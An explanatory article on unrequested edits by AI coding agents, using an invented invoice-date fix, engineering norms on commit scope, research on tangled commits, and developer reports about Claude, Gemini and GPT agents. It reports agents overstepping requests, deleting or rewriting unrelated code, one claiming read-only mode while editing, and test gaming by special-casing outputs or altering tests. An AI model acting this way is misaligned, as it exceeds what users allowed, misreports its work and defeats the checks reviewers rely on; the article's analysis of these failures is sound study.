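# Unrequested edits and collateral changes by AI coding agents

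## What counts as an unrequested edit

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by opening files, changing them and running commands until it finishes a task or needs help. An unrequested edit is a change the agent makes that the user didn't ask for and the task doesn't require. It may be as small as a renamed variable or as large as a rewritten file. Some unrequested edits improve the code, but they still count because the requested work would have been complete without them.

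### How an agent changes code

A project's code is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a record of their earlier versions. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools and returns their results to the model. Examples of harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. When a user asks for a fix to failing tests (small programs that run part of the code on a chosen input and check the result), the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The user doesn't need to say which files to read, and the agent can work across the whole project, whereas older assistants built into an editor had access only to the file on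 the screen. This wider access makes agents useful for fixing faults that span several files, but it also lets them edit several files when changing one would have been enough.

GitHub's glossary defines a diff as the difference between two saved versions of the code, displayed as what someone added or removed. A patch is the same set of changed lines, treated as something to apply to the code. A commit is a saved change, usually with a short message describing it. A pull request proposes to bring the commits from one branch, a parallel version of the code, into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues then discuss the diff line by line and automated checks run the tests. Once the required reviews and checks have passed, somebody merges the change, making it part of the shared code.

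### One request and the patches it might produce

In an invented example, a shop's billing software has a function, `invoice_date`, that turns a date into text for the invoice. The accountant's program rejects the invoices because their dates don't start with the year. The user types: "Invoice dates come out as 09/03/2026 and should be 2026-03-09. Please fix `invoice_date`." Changing one line is enough to fix this. In the diff below, a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign marks the new one. `%d`, `%m` and `%Y` stand for day, month and year.

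```diff
 def invoice_date(d):
-    s = d.strftime("%d/%m/%Y")
+    s = d.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
     return s
```

An agent could return exactly this. It could also rename `s` to `formatted_date`, or move the formatting into a new helper function that `invoice_date` calls. It could add an input check that returns an empty string when an order has no date. It could add an option for each customer to choose a format, or add an outside date library that the shop must then keep up to date. It might reformat the whole file, changing quotation marks and line breaks on eighty lines without changing what the code does. For consistency, it might also make the same change to the neighboring function `receipt_date`, which prints the day first on customers' receipts.

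Some edits that the user never mentioned are necessary for the requested change to work. Suppose that elsewhere in the project a function called `invoice_month` splits the text from `invoice_date` at the slashes and keeps the middle piece. The new text has no slashes, so `invoice_month` now crashes. The repair therefore has to include `invoice_month` and any other callers, the functions that use `invoice_date`. If the project keeps its date patterns in a shared file, the corrected line may also need an import, a line at the top of the file that makes the shared pattern available. An existing test that expects 09/03/2026 also has to change, because the user asked to replace that output.

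A new test is different because many reviewers would have asked for one, even though the repair works without it. The test might check that 9 March becomes 2026-03-09, so it would fail if someone later swapped the day and month.

| Group | Edits in the example | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for | The new pattern in `invoice_date` | The user named the function and the result |
| Needed, though not mentioned | The import, the repair of `invoice_month`, the new expected date in the old test | Without them the repair fails, or something else stops working |
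| Not needed, often welcome | A new test for the date format | The repair works without it, but it guards the result |
| Neither needed nor welcome | The new variable name, helper, input check, option, library, reformatting and changed `receipt_date` | The repair works without them, and the user must read, judge or undo them |

The new test and the new library are both unrequested edits under the definition above, so an unrequested edit is not necessarily unwelcome. The change to `receipt_date` is a collateral change, which is an unrequested edit outside the part of the code that the task concerns. The input check is inside the function the user named, so a reviewer is more likely to mistake it for part of the repair.

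### Asked, implied and merely plausible

An edit may be one the user asked for, one the request implies, or one that is merely plausible. It is implied if, without it, the requested result would fail or something that previously worked would break. The repair of `invoice_month` meets this test, as the line that splits the text at the slashes shows.

The input check also has a reason behind it, but a weaker one, because it rests on a guess that an order might one day arrive without a date. The configuration option likewise rests on a guess that a customer abroad might one day want a different format. Nothing in the request or the repository calls for either edit. One could make a dozen such guesses about nearly every function, so an agent that acts on each of them has no obvious place to stop.

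Now suppose the shop's records already contain orders without dates, so `invoice_date` crashes on them today. This is a real bug, but still not the one the user asked about. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss nearly this situation in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. They reason that a user probably wants the code as a whole to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one in hand, but should not necessarily fix them. In the shop example, the agent should therefore say in its closing message that orders without a date make the export crash. The user can then choose whether to leave the field empty, reject the order or look into how the dates went missing, a choice the agent would have made for them by editing the code.

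A user's request can also include instructions outside the prompt. Many projects keep standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model at the start of each session. If those instructions require a test with every change, a new test that would be merely welcome in another repository counts as requested in this one. The harness may also add its own rules. Anthropic gives the example of a co-author line in a commit, which can come from Claude Code's built-in instructions even though the user never wrote such a rule.

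### Why people disagree about the borders

Requests to coding agents are usually short. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends that a prompt state the goal, the relevant context, the constraints, and what must be true before the task is done, to help the agent stay within the task and make fewer assumptions. The user in the shop stated a goal and named one function but didn't mention receipts, tests or outside libraries, and most people would find it tedious to do so. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also observes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. The paper defines an overeager action as one that falls outside what the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly" and that changes something or reads sensitive data, which covers deleted files and altered settings as well as code. Nearly all the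 difficulty in applying this definition is in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises, because no procedure derives from one sentence everything its writer would accept.

Askell and colleagues say the aim is to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". An agent that reads the date request too literally changes the one line and leaves `invoice_month` broken, while one that reads it too liberally redesigns how the shop handles dates. They add that users have standards they would not think to mention, such as keeping the program in its current language. This guidance helps with the extremes but doesn't settle whether to add the helper function. If three functions in the file repeat the same formatting line, one reviewer will welcome a helper and another will ask why a date fix touches three functions.

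An agent can also fail by doing too little. Askell and colleagues hold that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers who build on that model, offers sample instructions against stopping early or ending with a list of next steps that the agent could have taken itself. By that standard, an agent that corrected the date and only remarked that `invoice_month` might need attention would have left the job half done. The sample instructions confine the extra steps to the scope of the task, and elsewhere the guide tells developers to specify how narrowly to scope a change and warns against unnecessary helper functions. The model is therefore encouraged both to finish the task and to limit its changes, and how much it should change depends on the disputed question of what "the task" includes.

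OpenAI's advice on when an agent should add tests has changed between models. Its prompting advice for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, includes adding tests when the code's behaviour changes. A new date format changes behaviour, so under that advice the agent would add a test to the shop's code. In the GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI advises against new tests unless the user requests them, the repository requires them, or the existing ones would miss a specific fault. The shop already has a test of the invoice date, which the agent has just corrected, so a second one would probably count as surplus under the newer advice.

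Researchers need a definition of unrequested edits that doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste if they want to measure the problem. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define over-editing as a repair that works but changes more code than the smallest fix requires. This definition suits a local repair like the one in the shop, but not a request for a new feature or a redesign, where the user may want a broad rewrite. The paper excludes such requests from its scope.

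### Two costs, and why passing tests do not reveal them

One problem is the extra reviewing time. Before merging a diff, somebody has to read it and decide what each changed line does and whether it belongs. The small patch for the shop takes a minute to review. Reformatting surrounds the one line that matters with eighty others, which the reviewer cannot safely skip because the change to `receipt_date` may be among them.

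The other is a hidden change of behaviour that nobody chose. Before the patch, an order without a date stopped the export with an error, and someone went to look. With the input check in place, the export goes through, the invoice has an empty date, and the shop hears about it from the accountant some weeks later. The check removed the error that exposed the missing date, even though it looks like added safety.

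Suppose the shop has a single test, which checks that 9 March comes out as 2026-03-09. The one-line patch passes, and so does the patch with the helper, the option, the library, the reformatting and the altered receipts. The new variable name should pass, since it doesn't change the output, but the test doesn't measure how long a person needed to read the patch. The test never supplies an order without a date, so passing it doesn't show how the input check handles one. It also doesn't cover receipts, so it can't detect the changes to them.

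Test coverage, which some teams measure, does not show whether an edit was needed. It is the share of code that runs during the tests. Every call to `invoice_date` now evaluates the condition in the new input check, so that line counts as covered, although nobody needed it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) object to coverage because it confuses code that the tests execute with code that the task requires.

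A stricter approach is to undo each edit in turn and see whether a test then fails. This would flag the input check and the new variable name as unnecessary. It would also wrongly flag the repair to `invoice_month`, which the shop needs, if no test runs that function. Goel and colleagues, who use this approach, warn that an edit may serve the developer's intent even if the tests pass without it. They therefore treat the share of edits that can be undone without a test failing as an upper limit on the share that is unnecessary.

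## What software engineers expected of a change before agents

Programmers disagreed about extra changes in a patch long before agents wrote patches. One common rule is that each commit should serve a single purpose, and another is that people should leave code a little cleaner than they found it. Someone who fixes the shop's `invoice_date` and notices the same formatting code in three places can't easily follow both rules in one commit.

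### One purpose per commit

Contributors to the Linux kernel mostly send their patches to a mailing list for review. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* gives the rule "Separate each logical change into a separate patch." A contributor who has fixed bugs in a driver and also made it faster should send two patches. A single change that touches many files belongs in one patch, because the rule separates changes by purpose. A contributor who moves code from one file to another must not edit it in the same patch. The diff shows the whole block as deleted from one file and added to the other, so a reader would struggle to spot a line that was also edited.

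The main reason for keeping changes separate is that a reviewer should be able to understand and check each patch by itself. A companion guide, *Posting patches*, describes a single patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some data structures and reformats the code. Reviewers will probably pass over it, and the project will lose the fix. Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a one-page note for Google's engineers, asks whether a reviewer of a 40-file pull request would notice one condition with its logic reversed. The same mistake is much easier to see if the condition and its test are the only changes.

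Separate commits are also easier to undo, because reverting a commit removes everything in it. Suppose the shop's date fix and the new date library arrive in one commit, and the library then crashes on the server. Reverting the commit removes the library but also brings back the old dates, which the accountant's program rejects. *Tips for productive Chromium code reviews*, from the developers of the browser on which Google Chrome is based, gives a similar reason for keeping refactoring apart from changes in behaviour. If the new behaviour breaks something, the author can withdraw it without having to withdraw and resubmit the refactoring too.

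The kernel's developers also want to be able to find the commit that broke something. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, has a command for this called `git bisect`. The developer names an old commit that worked and a recent one that doesn't. Git retrieves the commit halfway between them, the developer tests it, and the result rules out half of the remaining commits. Repeating this narrows a thousand commits to one in about ten tests. It works only if the kernel builds and runs at each step, so the kernel's guides require that it do so after every patch in a series. If the commit that caused the fault changed only one line, the developer has found the fault, but if it also reformatted eighty others, they still have to search those lines by hand.

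Google's *Small CLs* sets out much the same rule. A CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a change submitted for review, and it should usually be "one self-contained change". About 100 lines is normally reasonable and 1,000 is normally too large, and a reviewer may reject a change solely for its size. Refactoring usually goes in a separate change from a bug fix, but Google allows small cleanups, such as a better name for a local variable, in the same change as the fix. It also expects tests in the same change as the code they check. Under these rules, the shop's new variable name would be acceptable and the new test would be required.

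Developers can also split a change into too many pieces. According to *Posting patches*, a developer once sent the kernel's mailing list 500 separate patches to a single file, which made the developer unpopular there. Harold writes that some changes can't be small. For example, a new argument type in a widely used function may force edits to dozens of files. Such a change can still serve a single purpose.

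### Leaving code cleaner

The programmer Robert C. Martin stated the opposing norm in *The Boy Scout Rule*, a short essay in *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know*. He adapted the scouts' rule about campgrounds to code: "Always check a module in cleaner than when you checked it out." A module is a part of a program, and checking it in means saving the changed version to the shared repository. The rule applies no matter who made the mess. Martin asks for very little each time, perhaps one clearer variable name or one long function split in two. He argues that software deteriorates as people work on it, and that many small repairs would reverse the decline. But he wants the repair done before the module is checked in, so a programmer who follows the rule literally will often put it in the same commit as the requested work.

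Martin Fowler made a fuller case in *Opportunistic Refactoring* (2011). He says a programmer may restructure code before adding a feature to make the feature easier to add, remove duplication they find along the way, or improve how the pieces fit together once the feature works. If they spot a problem in a quite different part of the project, the distance shouldn't stop them from fixing it now, because "another day often doesn't come". He is recommending what the previous section calls collateral changes.

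Fowler cautions, though, that the code needs good tests and that programmers should be wary where the tests are weak. They also need to know when to stop, since each repair reveals another and a short job can turn into a long one. He presents his view that most teams refactor too little as an impression from experience. Other experienced programmers keep refactoring closer to the task. The Code Whisperer's *Refactoring Just Enough*, a programmer's list of working rules, limits it to code the programmer is about to work on and to what the present job needs, with a comment marking anything left for later.

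The boy scout rule leaves out the effect on the reviewer. *Refactoring Without Permission*, an essay by another programmer, describes a cleanup that goes into the same commit as a new feature. The reviewer receives forty changed lines and has to work out which of them alter what the program does. To be safe, the reviewer has to read all forty as possible bugs. The review takes two days, and the programmer learns not to clean up next time.

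Kent Beck's book *Tidy First?* offers a way to keep both norms. Beck calls a small improvement to the code's structure a tidying, as opposed to a change in the program's behaviour. In the chapter *Separate Tidying* he describes a loop that many programmers will recognise. They mix tidyings with behaviour changes, and reviewers complain that the pull requests are too long. They move the tidyings into their own pull requests, and reviewers complain that those are pointless, so they go back to mixing. Beck's answer is to keep them separate, with as few tidyings as possible in each pull request. For the shop, that might produce this series:

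```text
1. Reformat the billing file (same behaviour)
2. Move invoice date formatting into a helper (same behaviour)
3. Write invoice dates with the year first
```

A reviewer of the first two only has to confirm that the program behaves as before. The third changes the date pattern and fixes `invoice_month`, and the shop can revert it without losing the tidier code.

People seldom work in such a neat order. In *Getting Untangled* (2022), Beck describes a programmer who alternates between tidying and changing behaviour for an hour and ends up with a mixture of both. The programmer can submit it as it is, which is quick but "impolite to reviewers" and prone to errors. They can separate the pieces afterwards, which may be a lot of work. Or they can throw the work away and start again, tidying first, which Beck considers even more work but which leaves the clearest history.

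Beck also limits how much a programmer should tidy. In *Batch Sizes* (2022), he says that tidying serves the next change in behaviour, not a distant future. *Tidy First?* has a question mark in its title because being able to tidy something doesn't mean one should. In *First, After, Later, Never* (2022), he writes that the best reason to leave a mess alone is that nobody will ever change that code's behaviour again.

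### How often people mixed purposes anyway

A tangled change is a single commit that mixes unrelated purposes, such as a bug fix and a refactoring. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller classified more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects by reading the commit messages and the code. They labeled a commit tangled or single-purpose only when they had no doubt. Depending on the project, they labeled between 7% and 20% of bug fixes tangled. About three quarters of all tangled commits they found combined just two tasks.

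The two researchers were outsiders to these projects and couldn't tell whether most of the bug fixes were tangled. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports 298 tangled fixes, 251 single-purpose ones and 2,498 undecided. The true share of tangled fixes could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to about 92%.

Herzig and Zeller studied how tangled commits, which mix unrelated changes, affect research on defects. A common way to find bug-prone files is to count the bug fixes that touched each file. If a commit fixes a bug in one file and tidies another, both files are counted as having a bug. The researchers wrote a program to separate the tangled commits and counted again. On average, at least 16.6% of files had a different number of bugs, and about 17% of the files on the lists of the most bug-prone no longer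 belonged there. Some of the corrected counts are probably wrong too, because the program assigned about 79% of the edits correctly when the researchers tested it by merging two single-purpose commits.

*The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, an extended version of the study, found that the wrong counts made no significant difference to models that predict whether a file has any bugs, but that untangling changes could improve models that predict how many bugs it has.

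None of this measures harm to reviewers or users. Herzig and Zeller say that tangled changes cause no trouble in development, and they see no reason to forbid them. They argue that if a misleading method name caused a bug, renaming the method is part of the fix.

Herbold and colleagues had four people label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, and accepted a label if at least three of them agreed. Only 17% to 32% of the changed lines corrected the bug, and much of the rest was tests and documentation. In production code, which runs when people use the program, 66% to 87% of changed lines belonged to the fix, leaving 13% to 34% for refactoring, comments, spacing and unrelated improvements. The labellers reached no agreement on 14.3% of production lines, mostly because they couldn't settle whether a line was part of the fix. They could see the finished fix, whereas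 an agent has to make the same judgement before the fix exists.

Smaller studies had similar results. Herzig and Zeller cite work by Dallmeier, who reduced bug fixes from two projects to a set of changes that still made the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were responsible for the fix, though some of the others may have handled cases that no test covered. Herbold and colleagues report that Kirinuki and colleagues found the extra edits in tangled commits were mostly logging, refactoring and checks on conditions. The input check in the shop's patch is a check on a condition, so people were adding such edits to their fixes before agents did. Comparing agents' patches with perfectly minimal ones would therefore hold agents to a standard that human developers often missed.

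The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. Kochhar and colleagues found that 28% of the file changes in a sample of bug fixes contributed nothing to the fix, while the share in Mills and colleagues' data was between 32% and 50%. Papers can also cite different figures from the same study. Herbold and colleagues report that Tao and Kim found 78 tangled commits among 453, or 17%, whereas *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025) cites a figure of up to 29% from Tao and Kim.

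### Size, defects and review time

Other research concerns the size of a change, whether or not it mixes purposes. Goel and colleagues cite Nagappan and Ball (2005) and Kamei and colleagues (2013) for the finding that change size predicts defects. This correlation doesn't establish that size causes defects. Hard tasks tend to need more code and also produce more mistakes, and people may keep editing a part of the program because it already had problems. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether splitting a 1,000-line change into ten patches would reduce the number of bugs. A reviewer with limited time can still use size as a warning and start with the largest patches.

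The largest body of data on code review comes from Google. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) combined 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Goel and colleagues cite it for the finding that larger changes take longer to review. This too is a correlation, and a large change may also be riskier or come from someone new to the code. A causal link is more plausible here than with defects, because somebody has to read the extra lines. But the logs don't show how much review time an unneeded line adds. Google also lets reviewers refuse a change for being too large, so engineers may have split some of the largest changes before submitting them.

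### Whether the boy scout rule covers agents

An agent that renames a variable and extracts a helper during the date fix is doing roughly what Martin asks of people. But his rule and Fowler's advice depend on assumptions about the person tidying that may not hold for an agent.

Fowler relies on judgement, much of which comes from knowing the code. A programmer who has worked on the shop's billing for two years knows that customers want the day first on their receipts and leaves `receipt_date` alone. The agent works from what it has read in the session and its standing instructions. It can read a lot quickly, but the reason for the receipt format may not be written anywhere in the repository. Good tests would reduce the risk but not remove it. Goel and colleagues cite Dristi and Dwyer (2026) for the finding that refactorings by language models can change behaviour even when the existing tests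 pass.

Martin also has in mind a team whose members clean up after each other. A programmer who tidies badly has to answer the reviewer, as the kernel's guide requires, and will probably have to work with the resulting code. An agent can reply to a review comment, but if invoices go out without dates next month, the shop will call the person who merged the patch.

Programmers spend their own time on tidying, and if it makes a pull request too long, they wait for the review. That kept most extra tidying small without anyone having to set a limit, so Martin could safely ask for "at least one other thing" on every visit to the code. An agent can write eighty extra lines with almost no effort, but the user or reviewer still has to read them, which takes as long as it did before.

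The opposing view is that agents reduce the effort of tidying enough for teams to finally do it. If Fowler is right that most teams refactor too little, one reason is that features always seemed a better use of their time. An agent can rename a misleading function and update every caller while the programmer does something else. Beck's cleanest way to separate tangled changes is to start again and tidy first, which is also much less painful when an agent repeats the work. A team that forbade agents to tidy would give up these gains and might keep the neglected code that Martin complained about.

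This is a good argument for having agents tidy code, but not for including the tidying in the date fix. If the tidying takes little effort, so does a second commit. An agent that notices the repeated formatting code can finish the fix and offer the tidying as a separate pull request. The user would still have to be selective, because Beck's reviewers also complained about pull requests that contained only tidying, and a person has to read each one before merging it.

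## Developers' reports, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and within about a month it had a reputation for doing more than users asked. The launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, called it Anthropic's best coding model so far and included praise from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Many of the complaints that followed appeared on Cursor's forum.

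Forum posts often include details that an experiment doesn't record, such as what the person wanted and how long the repair took. But people seldom post about sessions in which the agent made only the requested change, and nobody counts those sessions. The posts therefore can't show how often agents make unrequested edits, however many people report the same problem.

### What users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet described

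Some users reported that the agent edited code when they had only asked a question. The person who started the thread *Claude 3.7 too eager to code* wanted to discuss ideas, but the agent kept adding and changing code despite a standing rule to plan first. Another user ended such messages with a capitalized instruction not to code anything, and said the model had never ignored it. A third had shortened the instruction to "aoni", for "analysis only, no implementation".

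The most concrete cases are in *Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?*. One user's web project contained class names from Tailwind, a styling library that wasn't installed, so the names did nothing. The user explained that the page already looked right and asked the agent to remove only the names. The agent removed them, then wrote new styling rules to imitate what Tailwind would have done, which broke the page. Someone who removes styling classes often does want to keep the styling, so the extra edit had a plausible reason, but the user had ruled it out in the request.

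The same user had connected the agent to a database of their tasks and asked it to check what was due that day. It checked, then immediately began carrying out the tasks. Another time, it finished the requested changes and then ran builds and created duplicate test files before the user could review the changes. The user thought it was "kinda nice" of the agent to be thorough but hadn't expected it.

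Other users described long runs of unrequested fixes. One person in *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor* said that at the first error in its own code, the agent began working on the error and lost track of the original goal. It also edited generated files, which another program writes and may overwrite, although the user's rules forbade this. Someone else saw it spend five minutes going in the wrong direction and adding unwanted code. In *Who is the over-zealous actor*, a user who had told the agent not to touch the page styling noticed unwanted changes only after a couple of commits and spent 40 minutes repairing them.

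Many of these users compared the model with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several switched back to the older model. The person who started the comparison thread switched after a day because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was easier to control. Few said Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't program. One participant thought it wrote better code in general, despite some annoying habits. In *Claude 3.7 Not following directions*, amirshawn (2025), a user of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, similarly reported far better code with fewer mistakes, but a consistent failure to follow directions.

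The posts are good evidence that the behaviour existed, because people working on unrelated projects described it in similar terms. They also show that it affected which model people chose. Some users may have chosen an agent that wrote worse code because it stopped when they wanted it to.

### The model or the editor

Cursor made Agent its default mode in version 0.46, according to the changelog entry *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025), dated 19 February. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* dates the model's release to five days later. Anyone who first noticed the extra edits in March had quite possibly changed both the model and the harness.

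Before version 0.46, Cursor had separate tabs called Chat and Composer. Cursor's forum announcement, *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!*, describes a single menu that replaced them. The menu defaulted to Agent for new and existing users, and also offered an Edit mode for more precise changes and an Ask mode for questions. One person in *Claude 3.7 too eager to code* guessed that Agent was the old Composer and Ask was the old Chat. They had always used Chat for controlled work because it changed nothing until told to, while Composer tended to make sweeping changes to code that already worked.

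If the guess is right, people who used to ask questions in Chat were now asking them in a mode meant for editing files, and they might have received unwanted edits from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. That would make the complaint about questions weak evidence against the new model. The Tailwind case is harder to explain this way, because that user asked for one edit and also received another they hadn't requested.

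Users noticed the problem and argued about it. Their posts contain several informal comparisons, which differ in what the user had changed:

| What the user changed | What they reported | Thread | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, from Claude 3.5 in Cursor 0.45 to Claude 3.7 in Cursor 0.46 | Clear directions used to work, but now produced extra code | *Who is the over-zealous actor* | Either |
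| The model, from Claude 3.7 back to 3.5 | The agent was easier to control | *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor* | The model |
| The harness, from Cursor to Windsurf or Claude Code | Sonnet caused no problems | *Who is the over-zealous actor* | Cursor |
| The harness, from an earlier Cursor to version 0.47 | Claude 3.7 became "far more tame" | *Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?* | Cursor |

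Users who went back to the older model came closest to testing the model's own effect, because most of them seem to have stayed in Cursor. But they knew which model they were using, and they didn't report giving both models the same task. Expectations can also favour the new model. The person who started the thread about Cursor 0.46 admitted a bias towards believing Claude 3.7 was better. Another participant had seen the same behaviour for six months, back to Cursor 0.43 and Claude 3.5, and blamed neither the new version of Cursor nor the new model.

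The OpenHands complaint is more useful evidence because Cursor's new default mode can't have caused it. Aider's *Release history*, the change log of a coding tool that runs in a terminal, lists a new "overeager" mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, intended to keep the model within the requested scope. Aider released the mode in late March 2025, a month after the model came out. It probably wouldn't have added a setting for one model unless that model had caused trouble in Aider itself. Later that spring, Aider turned the same setting on by default for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trouble wasn't confined to Anthropic's models.

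Cursor may also be partly responsible. In *Proactive / Extra changes*, a user suggested that the harness's instructions told the model to avoid asking the user for help, so an agent that met something it didn't understand would keep trying to fix it. The user didn't report testing this, but it would explain the long runs of self-assigned fixes. The explanation requires both a model that tends to carry on and a harness that discourages it from stopping. Both probably contributed in 2025, but forum posts don't show how much each did.

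### Deletions and rewrites in Google's editor

Users of Antigravity, Google's coding editor, made similar complaints about its agents on Google's developer forum. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, erdem_inaga described asking for a few new lines or an update to one function, mostly in Python files. The diff sometimes removed large blocks of unrelated code. A needless new variable name takes the reviewer some time, but a deletion like this can lose working code if the user accepts it.

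Someone replying in the thread asked for the Antigravity version, the selected model, the prompt, and the code before and after, all of which would be needed to reproduce the fault. The original post included none of these, so readers can't tell from it whether a Gemini model was responsible.

The 2026 thread *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?* opens with a more detailed account. The user would have the model generate a large piece of code, which the editor displayed as a pending change. While reading it, they would ask a question about one line, and the model would start editing again instead of answering. The editor grouped the new edits with the pending code, so rejecting them discarded the whole block, including the code the user wanted to keep.

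Instructions didn't reliably help. One participant wrote a long set of rules called "gemini-safe", which forbade Gemini 3.1 Pro to touch any file until the user said something like "implement" or "go". Another tried similar rules and posted a screenshot of the agent stating that it was in read-only mode while it edited files. A third also had the opposite problem. When they asked for a change, the agent sometimes analysed the project for many minutes and then asked whether they wanted it. One participant eventually settled for a way to reject the edits that the agent made against instructions.

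The person who started the thread said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had none of these faults and would answer questions for a whole session without overwriting a pending change. A year earlier, Cursor's users had been complaining about a Claude model. A reputation for overeager editing therefore seems to apply to a particular model in a particular harness, and may not carry over to the same company's next release.

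### Experienced developers disagree

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published notes on his use of coding agents, and bigwheels (2026) quoted them at length on the discussion site Hacker News. Karpathy had seen agents change or remove code that was "orthogonal to the task", and instructions in his CLAUDE.md file hadn't prevented this. He still considered the agents a large net gain. His account is useful because he wasn't writing to complain about one product or explain why he had given it up.

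The programmer ezyang (2025) describes reviewing pull requests that contain overly defensive code, like the input check in the shop's patch. ezyang's review comments are meant for the colleague who submitted the patch, who either hadn't read the code or thought the checks were sensible. If the only aim were to remove the code, ezyang could give the comments directly to Claude Code. Sometimes the two colleagues first have to agree on a fact about the whole system, which in the shop's case would be whether an order can ever lack a date.

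Developers don't report unrequested edits that they don't notice or don't mind, so forum posts leave out some over-editing. Posts also leave out most sessions in which the agent made no unrequested edits. The first omission makes over-editing look rarer than it is, the second makes it look more common, and the posts don't show which effect is larger.

In April 2026, an article reporting an experiment on over-editing was followed by a long Hacker News discussion, *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*. Many commenters recognised the problem. One reported cutting about 80% of the generated code from some hobby projects and losing hardly any functionality. Another described an agent changing ten files and adding hundreds of lines when a few lines in one file would have been enough.

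Two commenters described unrequested changes by OpenAI's models. One, whinvik, found GPT-5.4 excellent at following instructions precisely but thought it always did a bit too much. Another, aerhardt, asked Codex, running the same model, to prepare a website for translation into other languages. It followed the official guidelines well, then rewrote the text and layout of every page. The damage was small because the text was a placeholder, but preparing a site for translation is no reason to redesign its pages.

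Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote by contrast that he had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while". He looked for the experiment's prompts and found what he thought were the right ones in a file last edited eight months earlier. An experiment with older prompts, or without the instructions a current harness supplies, might well produce more over-editing than Willison sees in his daily work.

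How people work with agents may explain part of the disagreement. The commenter hathawsh also saw little over-editing in Claude Code, but corrected the agent whenever it happened and had it record the lesson in a file for later sessions. Another daily user, graybeardhacker, asked for minimal changes, told the agent never to make whitespace-only changes, and then chose which changes to commit. These habits make both users' experiences a poor test of what the agent does when left alone. A developer who works this way could truthfully report that the problem was gone while a colleague using the same model still saw it every day.

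Other commenters complained that agents edit too little. One of them, recursivecaveat, found agents' code wordy but their diffs too small. In their example, an agent adds an ugly workaround and a comment blaming a bug in some tool, although fixing the tool in another file would be very easy. Another commenter, jstanley, often wanted agents to change more of the existing code, but thought the right amount depended on the project. A large application that has run for decades probably needs the smallest possible change, while a three-day-old experiment can be rewritten.

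Commenters disagreed about which company's models did more. One preferred Claude to GPT because it understood the larger assignment and did all of it, though it sometimes did more than necessary. This commenter would presumably have welcomed some of the edits that led Cursor users to return to Claude 3.5. Another found GPT models very easy to steer. A ranking based on counts of such remarks would reflect people's preferences as much as the models' behaviour.

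The commenters' explanations also contradict each other. One half-seriously suspected companies of making agents write too much in order to sell more tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually measure and charge for a model's work. In contrast, recursivecaveat suspected that agents make only local fixes to save tokens. Another commenter thought the models had learned from many examples of cleaned-up files and few of three-line fixes. This is plausible, but a user who sees only the finished patch can't check it.

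The discussion isn't evidence of a trend either. Willison's remark suggests that agents had improved by spring 2026, but whinvik's comment about a model then in use suggests that some still did too much. Both were writing from memory about different tasks. Their comments also predate the autumn 2026 models, so they can't show whether those models over-edit less.

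## What model makers say in announcements, system cards and prompting guides

Users who complained about Claude 3.7 Sonnet could rarely tell whether the model or the editor was at fault. Model makers can test the model and the editor separately and read transcripts of their own staff's sessions, but they also sell the models. They have more reason to admit a fault in a prompting guide, which helps developers who already use the model, than in a launch announcement, which is meant to attract customers. They also publish system cards, which report their tests of a new model's abilities and risks.

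### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the gaming of tests

Anthropic didn't mention unrequested edits when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the customers it cited, Vercel praised the model's precision in complex agent workflows and Canva praised a sharp drop in errors, but neither comment was about patch size. Anthropic also reported a result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, though a model can solve an issue and still make unrequested edits.

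Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has a chapter on a different fault, "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". After several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the value a test expected, or changed the test to match the code's output. In the shop, this would be like returning 2026-03-09 for 9 March and leaving every other date wrong. Anthropic traced the fault to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns a score for its results. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task.

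An agent that over-edits completes the task and then makes changes the user didn't ask for, unlike one that games a test, which does less than the user asked. The two faults overlap when an agent rewrites a test that the user didn't want changed. Anthropic suggests watching for unexpected changes to test files, which would catch that edit but not an unnecessary helper function. None of the system card's seven chapters is about extra edits.

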